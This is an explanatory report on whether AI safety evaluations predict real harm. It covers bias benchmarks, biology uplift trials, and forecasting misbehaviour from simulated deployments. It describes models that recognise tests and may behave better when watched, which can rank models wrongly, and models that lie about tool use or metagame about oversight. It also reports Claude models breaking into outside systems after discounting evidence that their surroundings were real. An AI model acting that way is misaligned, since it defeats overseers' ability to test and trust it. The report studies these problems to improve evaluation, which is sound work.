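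Part of the reason may be that BBQ accuracy averages two kinds of question. When Ren and colleagues scored them separately, the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −0.37 with capability, while the questions that supply the missing information had a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on the second kind depends partly on reading comprehension, although a biased model may still choose the stereotyped answer over the one in the text. Evaluators should therefore report the two scores separately. This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark Desai and colleagues found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

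The DecodingTrust-Fair test has a different flaw. A model must predict whether a person earns over $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and sex, and it loses points if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real income inequality may therefore score worse. The test's rankings correlated more closely with those of knowledge tests than with those of other bias tests.

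### Bias tests and bias in applications

Researchers on bias ran into the problem of unvalidated proxies well before chatbots. Earlier language systems used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. The standard bias test for embeddings, WEAT, compares how close two groups of words are to male and female words:

*s*(*w*) = average cos(*w*, male words) − average cos(*w*, female words)

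WEAT = [average *s*(career words) − average *s*(family words)] / standard deviation of *s*

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is higher when two words' embeddings point in more similar directions. Many researchers tried to lower this score because they assumed this would make applications built on the embeddings less biased.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias in embeddings predicts bias in the applications built on them. They made embeddings more or less biased, then measured the bias of both the embeddings and the applications. One application identified whom a pronoun refers to, and its bias was the gap in performance between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that don't. The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish. No correlation held across all conditions.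 For pronouns, the correlation was moderately positive with one type of embedding and absent with another. In some of the hate-speech experiments, it was negative.

Part of the problem was that WEAT's word lists covered subjects such as maths and art, while the pronoun test was about jobs. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings and took WEAT's words from the application's own test data. For pronouns, the rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the original lists. For gender bias in hate-speech detection, it stayed between −0.14 and 0.33 even with matched words.

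The high correlations probably make WEAT look more reliable than it is. Katô and Miyao also used the matched words, plus similar ones, to vary the bias between embeddings, so WEAT was measuring what they had varied. Although WEAT could rank these embeddings, even a score of zero didn't mean an embedding was unbiased, since one with that score still produced a performance gap of about 0.1 in the pronoun application.

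Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, found a similar dependence on data in a newer kind of model. Their proxy was how easily gender could be extracted from the model's internal representations, and their outcome was bias in predicting people's occupations from biographies. The proxy explained 57% of the variance in the outcome when they computed it on the biographies, but only 2.5% when they computed it on the pronoun sentences.

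The outcome measure can be just as fragile. The researchers also correlated the share of women in each occupation with the gap in the model's precision between women and men. For the same model, the correlation was 0.71 on the original test data and −0.89 after they removed biographies to balance the sexes within each occupation.

### Realistic tasks

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, studied the same question in chat models. They compared short, artificial tests of gender bias with three tasks that people might set: writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given job, inventing a typical user of a product, and writing an exercise for English learners. They scored the results for 40 occupations in three ways, including how often the character's gender matched the stereotype for the job.

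Among three sizes of Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three artificial measures. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of task and measure, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results for four Google models were similar. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a developer who replaced the artificial test with bedtime stories would have learned little about bias in language exercises.

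Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and Lum and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves instead of taking them from real users. But later work also finds that measured bias depends on the task. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tested seven models on tasks ranging from explicit decisions to filling in blanks. The models went against stereotypes on tasks that resembled well-known bias tests and reproduced the same stereotypes on less direct ones. One plausible explanation is that developers have trained models on material similar to the tests.

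The strongest evidence for using a proxy comes from *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports a strong correlation between bias measured on synthetic text and on real text. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other results, because replacing real text with synthetic text is a smaller change than replacing a story with a fill-in-the-blank question. An evaluator with limited resources should probably switch to synthetic text before changing the task.

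### Checking a new safety test

An evaluator can examine a new safety test without data on harm. Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers and scores, so the evaluator only needs to run the new test on some of the same models.

1. Check that the scores aren't bunched at the top or bottom, and record whether a filter blocked any prompts.
2. Correlate the test with a capability score, both across all models and among models of similar capability.
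3. Correlate it with tests of the same concept, preferably ones that use other formats.
4. Correlate it with tests of other concepts that use the same format.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 using partial correlations that adjust for capability.

The last step, controlling for capability, can change the conclusion. Suppose a new honesty test correlates at 0.5 with an established one, which looks like moderate agreement. If the new test correlates with capability at 0.8 and the established one at 0.6, the partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.48) / √(0.36 × 0.64), or about 0.04, so capability accounts for nearly all of the agreement.

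| Result | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Strong correlation with capability, in either direction | The test mostly measures capability | Check whether it predicts harm better than capability alone |
| Agrees with tests in the same format, but not with tests of the same concept in other formats | Format effect | Put some of the questions in another format and compare |
| Agrees with tests of the same concept in other formats, even after adjusting for capability | The tests share something specific, perhaps the concept | Compare the scores with observed misbehaviour |
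| Agrees with nothing | Noise, or a property that no other test covers | Run the test again on the same models |

In the last case, running the test again can reveal noise. If the models' ranking changes, the test is too unreliable to use. If the ranking stays the same, the test is measuring something stable, and the evaluator should read the models' answers to find out what.

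## Testing dangerous-capability scores against trials with people

A test of hazardous knowledge is useful only if it predicts what people could do with a model's help. Researchers can measure that help by giving the same task to people with and without the model. The improvement in results with the model is called uplift.

### The steps from a score to harm

A model with a high score contributes to harm only if several other things also happen, and each kind of study covers only some of them.

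| Step | Where researchers can observe it |
|---|---|
| The model gives a correct and useful answer | Benchmarks |
| A person obtains the answer and understands it | Computer-based trials |
| The person carries out the task | Laboratory trials |
| The person has the intent and the means | Investigations of real misuse |
| Nobody stops them | Tests of safeguards, records of incidents |

Since every step is necessary, a low score is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. A model that can't answer the questions can't help much, but a model that answers them correctly may still fail to help a beginner.

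Trials can't measure harm directly, because researchers can't ethically let volunteers attempt an attack, and real attacks are so rare that even a very large study would probably record none. Researchers have to use safer tasks instead, which makes the trial another proxy. Trials also supply the equipment and recruit people who don't want to hurt anyone, so researchers learn nothing from them about intent and little about whether attackers could get what they need.

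Evidence on the last two steps comes from real use. Anthropic (2026) examined cases in which people had misused its models, and tried to estimate how much the models had added to the speed, scale and depth of the harm. These people did have intent, but the study had no randomised comparison group without a model. Safeguards can also fail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's filters against biological misuse didn't run on contractors' chats for eleven months, though this isn't evidence that anyone misused the model.

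Uplift at one step needn't raise the overall risk by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a future finding of fivefold uplift in laboratory work would coincide with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The two numbers would be consistent if, for example, a quarter of the present risk came from people whom models help and the rest stayed the same, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. No trial has measured this predicted link.

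### Answering biology questions on a computer

Two studies published in February 2026 measured uplift in biology at different steps. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and computer tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between having models and only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, mostly did one coding task each, with or without models.

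Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a virology design task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Much of a model's help might otherwise have been in finding that paper. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, novices with models scored 0.277, compared with 0.051 for novices without models and 0.222 for experts without models.

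Models working alone often score higher than the people using them, as in ChatBench. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492, while novices using models scored 0.253. So even at the second step, a benchmark score can overstate how well a novice does with the model. Safeguards made little difference here, since 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

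The study is better evidence about these tasks than about novices in general, because so few people answered the written questions. Its outcome is also a benchmark score, although a person supplies the answers, so it can't show whether someone who answers a question about a laboratory procedure could perform it.

### Completing tasks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this third step. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. They received goals and safety training but no instructions for the tasks. The models' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what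 the models could contribute without them.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Models may therefore have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

With so few completions, one or two people can change the result. One more success in the model group would have raised the ratio to 0.99, and two more to 1.18. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at the rate they saw. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group.

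They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

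The results for partial progress were more favorable to the models. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The 21 results aren't independent, though, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A separate analysis of how far people got put the probability that models helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Most likely, models helped beginners start and get further, but the trial couldn't establish whether they helped them finish.

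### Why 4.16 and 1.42 are different quantities

It is tempting to conclude that models help three times as much on a computer as in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests more cautiously that uplift may be greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Dividing one number by the other would be a mistake, because one appears to be an odds ratio and the other is a ratio of success rates:

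odds ratio = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)]

ratio of rates = *p*₁/*p*₀

Here *p*₁ is the success rate with models and *p*₀ is the rate without them. Zhang and colleagues describe the interval around 4.16 as an odds-ratio interval, and report that models raised adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a rate of 5% to about 18%, which is consistent with those figures. That is about 3.6 times the original rate, so "4.16 times as accurate" somewhat overstates the gain.

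The two measures differ much more when the task is easier. In the cell-growing task, 55.3% of people succeeded without models and 68.8% succeeded with them, so the ratio of rates was 1.25 and the odds ratio was 1.79. Even if everyone with a model had succeeded, the ratio of rates would have been only 1.81, so a fourfold gain was impossible.

The two numbers also differ in kind, since the first describes correct answers to questions, many of them given by the same ten people, while the second is a prediction about people completing a typical laboratory task. Model age doesn't explain the gap, because both studies used models from about mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

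*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes the ratio of performance with a model to performance without one as the standard measure of uplift. The ratio is easy to understand, but unstable when few people succeed unaided. If only people with the model succeed, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that the model has created a new capability. This can also happen by chance. If the true completion rate is 1% with or without a model, a trial the size of the laboratory study has about a 25% chance of producing an infinite ratio. Researchers should report both success rates as well as the ratio.

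### Wrong advice and newer models

One explanation for the weak laboratory result is that beginners lacked manual skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another explanation is that participants didn't know how to use the models well, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image. But people who used models more weren't noticeably more successful at growing cells.

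A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the models themselves help explain the lack of uplift. It examined conversations and laboratory notebooks from one task whose first step, choosing materials, could be done entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the original study had counted 56 as requesting the right ones, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

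The success rate at the manual stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, instead of the 21% implied by the original count. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others wouldn't necessarily have done as well with better advice. Still, some of the failure occurred before manual skill mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift.

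No completed laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to be public yet. The 2025 trial used mid-2025 models, so its result is a poor guide to the risk from current models, and it does not estimate the worst case. Participants could also switch freely between models, so the trial gives roughly one data point for a mixture of models and can't show how well benchmark scores predict uplift across models.

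In a piece published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors proposes running such trials about every six months to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers run on every model. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, though later ones should be quicker. Two trials a year would take five years to produce ten data points for a correlation. Testing several models separately in each trial would be faster but would need many more participants.

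### How developers use the trials

Developers have to decide on safeguards before they have evidence from trials with people. METR notes that developers could once cite scores below expert level as evidence of low risk, but models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections, which it described as a precaution, because its tests could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with a basic science background. If a developer keeps protections until it can rule out uplift, an inconclusive trial isn't a reason to remove them.

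For more advanced threats, trials can support a decision that a model falls below a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that none of the biology PhDs who tried to plan catastrophic scenarios using Claude Mythos Preview produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Anthropic used this result as part of its case that the model couldn't provide the kind of help a world-leading expert could. It measured uplift against the tools of 2023, which gives a larger figure than a comparison with today's other models would. It also acknowledged that the link between measured uplift and real-world risk is still hard to quantify.

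By September, much of the evidence came from expert judgment. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, biology experts gave the model a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Of three chemistry experts, two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it zero. Such ratings are faster to collect than trial results, but they depend heavily on the rater and don't measure what the same person could do without the model.

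The company treats the model as having passed its lower threshold, for help with known weapons, because it can't confidently rule that out. It may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier if the results are unlikely to change the assessment. It also plans to retire one automated biology test because it doubts that the results are meaningful proxies for whether the designs would work, a failure of construct validity that more runs wouldn't fix.

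### Validating safe tasks by correlation

Since researchers can't test people on dangerous tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether safer proxy tasks are good substitutes. They would pair each proxy task with a target task, measure uplift on both, and compute Pearson's *r* across the pairs, for which they recommend a minimum of 0.25. They would also score how similar the paired tasks are in features such as required expertise and tools, and estimate how similarity affects the chance that a proxy is valid.

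The targets can't be the truly dangerous tasks, because the method is meant to avoid measuring uplift on those. Researchers would have to validate proxies on milder targets and assume that the relationship extends to more dangerous ones. In the paper's worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. The numbers behind this estimate are only illustrative, and with them even a task with no similarity would have a 68% chance.

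The minimum is also inconsistent. The appendix sets it at a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6% of the variance. The main text suggests that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variance in new data, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5.

Even the lower figure would take a lot of data. Fisher's transformation gives the number of task pairs needed to distinguish a correlation *r* from zero:

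*n* = [(1.96 + *z*(power)) / *z*(*r*)]² + 3

For *r* = 0.25, *z*(*r*) is 0.255. With the usual 80% power, *z*(power) is 0.84 and the study needs about 123 pairs. With the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for safety studies, it needs about 202 pairs. Each pair requires two estimates of uplift, so the smaller study needs about 246 estimates. Vaccaro and colleagues list only nine earlier public evaluations of people using models for harmful tasks, and four of those don't report how many people took part.

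These numbers hold only if researchers measure uplift without error. If both measurements had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.125, and 80% power would require about 500 pairs. It is harder to show that a correlation exceeds the minimum than to show that it exceeds zero. If the true value were 0.5, about 94 precisely measured pairs would give an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval lay above 0.25. If the true value were exactly 0.25, no number of pairs would reliably put the whole interval above 0.25.

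A correlation of 0.25 can be useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, because a small average improvement adds up and the employer can tolerate individual mistakes. With severe harms, however, one missed danger could outweigh every correct prediction. Suppose that proxy and target uplift are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.25, and an evaluator flags the tenth of tasks with the highest proxy uplift. The evaluator would catch only about 19% of the tasks in the top tenth for target uplift, compared with 10% by choosing at random. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator would catch only about 32%.

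Another limitation is that the correlation compares tasks, while a developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how much it raises uplift on a particular task. Vaccaro and colleagues separately suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores across models, which is closer to what a developer needs but requires trials of many models. Like any correlation, neither the one across tasks nor the one across models would reveal that a proxy understates the level of uplift.

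A better criterion would require the upper limit of the predicted uplift to fall below the largest uplift that the developer is willing to accept. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a similar approach for trials, in which a claim of safety needs evidence that the effect lies within limits set in advance. The choice of threshold matters because, for mid-2025 models used by novices on those tasks, the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62 would rule out the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a safety concern, but not a doubling.

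## Comparing predicted misbehaviour with deployment records

Catastrophic harm is too rare and dangerous to wait for, but developers can count ordinary misbehaviour, such as inventing facts, in conversations after release. They can therefore check whether a safety forecast came true. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested forecasts of this kind on OpenAI's models. Their method, deployment simulation, has the candidate model answer real past conversations:

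1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in a copy of the environment that users would have.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add them to the list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind, and record the share of replies that a grader model flags. This share is the forecast.
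5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare.

Most safety tests use prompts chosen for their difficulty, so a developer can't treat the failure rate as a measure of how often the model fails in deployment. A random sample of real conversations gives that frequency directly. The simulation covers only one reply, so it misses how users adapt to a new model, although simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

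The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the researchers revised their forecasts after the model's release but fixed them before looking at the outcomes. They studied the earlier releases retrospectively. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attachments and people who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so the results apply mainly to ordinary consumer chat.

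### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, across nine kinds of forbidden content and three changes of model. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

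Three of the hard prompts' six errors were ties. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change in extremist content. The researchers fairly counted each tie as an error, since the developer got no warning, but harder prompts might have prevented the ties. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

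### The previous rate as a baseline

The simulation also forecasts how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

Much of that correlation comes from pooling common and rare kinds of misbehaviour, just as pooling small and large models makes benchmarks correlate. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Anyone who knew that invented facts are common and extremist content is rare could have produced a high correlation without simulating anything.

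The obvious baseline is to assume that each rate will match the previous model's. In the published figures for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the simulation has a correlation of 0.88 and a typical error (a geometric mean) of a factor of 1.75, compared with 0.87 and 1.80 for the baseline. Here are five of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
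|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Remarking in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was about 21 times too low and got the direction of change wrong.

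To remove the effect of the base rates, one can correlate the predicted change with the actual change:

predicted change = log(forecast / previous rate)

actual change = log(actual rate / previous rate)

For GPT-5.4, this correlation is only 0.39, with a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.71. Without calculator hacking, it would be 0.73. The simulation therefore seems to carry information about changes, but a developer can't exclude the worst failure after seeing the results. Even 0.39 may be slightly too high, because both changes are calculated from the same previous rate, and any error in that rate shifts both in the same direction.

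The researchers had also registered a formal test of whether the simulation would beat the previous rate. They scored each forecast *p* by how improbable it made the outcome:

score = −[*f* ln *p* + (1 − *f*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *f* is the share of real replies that the grader flagged, and lower scores are better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). The scoring rule gives common misbehaviour the most weight, so the 2.5-fold error on invented facts worsened the average more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The simulation's success on lying about tools almost exactly offset its error on invented facts, so three categories largely decided the result.

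The simulation did better than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had to correct an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

The simulation did best in categories where rates changed substantially. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, but can see where the forecast differs from the previous rate by at least that factor. The forecast was closer in 4 of the 8 categories where it did, and the previous rate was closer in the rest.

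A developer might forecast more accurately by using the simulation only to estimate the relative change. If simulated harassment falls by 3% from the old model to the new one, the forecast would be 3% below the old model's real rate. This cancels any bias that affects both simulations equally. On the nine content categories for GPT-5.4, this method would have cut the typical error from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4, compared with 1.6 when the old model's real rate is used as the forecast. This calculation used outcomes that were already known, so the method still needs testing on a new release.

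### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations after release:

forecast / actual = (simulated on old conversations / simulated on new conversations) × (simulated on new conversations / actual)

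The first ratio reflects the change in conversations, and the second reflects the environment. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The largest errors came mostly from imperfectly reproducing the deployment environment. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from that behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later releases can show how much it helped.

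Changes in conversations still matter. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of that variation. The researchers had sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think sampling from the most recent weeks might have been better.

The environment is hardest to copy when a model acts as an agent, because it may read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code, examples of earlier responses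 and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compared each simulated session with the real one. It picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. When the simulator had none of this help, the figure was 11.6%. These results don't validate the forecasts themselves, because a simulation that convinces a judge could still produce the wrong rates of misbehaviour.

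### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer the last message in 100,000 conversations. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Forecasts of which of two models would misbehave more were right 63.9% of the time, clearly better than chance but much worse than a developer could do.

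Companies also usually hide their models' reasoning from outsiders, and the graders used that reasoning to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. WildChat consists of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

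### When the model recognises a test

Traditional safety tests can also mispredict behaviour because the model detects it is being tested. To measure this evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues used separate copies of GPT-5.2 to read its transcripts. One classified each transcript as coming from a test or from a real user. Others searched the model's reasoning for explicit remarks about being tested, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or score its work.

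| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Explicit remark about an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations.

The first row shows that tests are easy to recognise, mostly from their format, such as a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. It doesn't show that the model under test noticed on its own that it was being tested, or that it behaved differently as a result.

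If models behave better when they notice they are being tested, a test can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose model A misbehaves in 1% of the runs it takes to be real and model B in 0.5%, and neither misbehaves when it recognises a test. If A recognises 90% of test runs and B recognises 50%, A's measured rate is 0.1% and B's is 0.25%. A looks safer, although it will misbehave twice as often after release. More test questions wouldn't help, because both measured rates are already exact.

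Evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is less direct. In the OpenAI study, monitors judged that remarks about being tested and metagaming influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. But a monitor can only infer that influence from the model's written reasoning. A better experiment would give the model the same task with and without the cues that reveal a test, and change nothing else.

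Developers and reviewers treat evaluation awareness as an unsolved problem. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that it might weaken the results of the company's alignment tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Believing that a situation is a test could also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. We can't tell from these cases what the models would have done without the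 false instructions, but the cases make it risky to assume that believing it is being tested always makes a model look safer than it is.

### Failures too rare to sample

Even a perfectly realistic simulation can miss rare failures. If a failure has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit on the rate after a clean result:

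*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a developer finds no failures in a million conversations, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 333,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of that size. The developer would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, yet a service that handled a billion conversations would produce about a hundred such failures.

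The limit is weaker for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has thought of, because a single odd reply is easy to overlook. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. If so, finding nothing ruled out only new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. The assumption has little support so far. The search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that was one fairly common behaviour.

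Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same reasoning to red-team tests, which try to provoke harmful replies. The table shows the chance that a model would pass with no failures. The first two columns match existing public benchmarks.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
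| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

So a clean result can be strong evidence about common failures, but it is weaker evidence about rare ones. If an evaluator is deciding between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a model that passes all 520 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and an evaluator who had thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44% chance.

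These figures assume the prompts are independent, but benchmark designers often write many versions of the same request. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of just 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This doesn't show that the benchmark prompts are unlike real attacks, and there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. But without some assumption connecting test prompts to real ones, passing the test puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

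Williams and colleagues suggest measuring rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose that 1% of conversations concern a risky subject and that failures happen only in those, at a rate of one in 100,000. The overall rate is then one in ten million. A random sample of a million conversations would probably contain no failures, but a million conversations on the risky subject would contain about ten. Multiplying the rate observed in the risky sample by 0.01 gives the overall rate. This estimate will be too low if failures also happen in conversations wrongly assumed to be safe. If they happened in one in a million of the other conversations, the true overall rate would be about eleven times the estimate.

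Another approach is to extrapolate from the prompts already tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which Williams and colleagues cite among methods for rare failures, estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a failure, even if that probability is tiny. The highest probability found rises as evaluators try more prompts, and they can extend this trend to forecast the highest probability among many more prompts than anyone has tested. For example, if the highest were one in a million among 1,000 prompts and one in 100,000 among 10,000, the trend would suggest one in 10,000 among 100,000. This method can't forecast a failure that needs a tool or a kind of request missing from the tested prompts.

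Skilled attackers can also provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur gives the example of a red team whose campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both, its failure doesn't change the odds. Evaluators therefore need to try their methods on a model known to have the flaw and on one known to lack it. Kaur observes that laboratories often build models with known flaws but rarely report how often their tests detect them.

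### From graded misbehaviour to recorded incidents

All these rates count replies that a grader flagged, and most flagged replies probably hurt nobody. A reply that passes can still do harm because the result depends on who receives it and what they do next, as with biological uplift.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) used a language model to judge the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge rated the same answers with and without a description of the person asking. For highly vulnerable people, such as someone with heavy debts and little support, the average rating fell from about 5 out of 7 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) when the judge knew their circumstances. Including up to five facts about the person in the question improved the advice but didn't close the gap between the two ratings.

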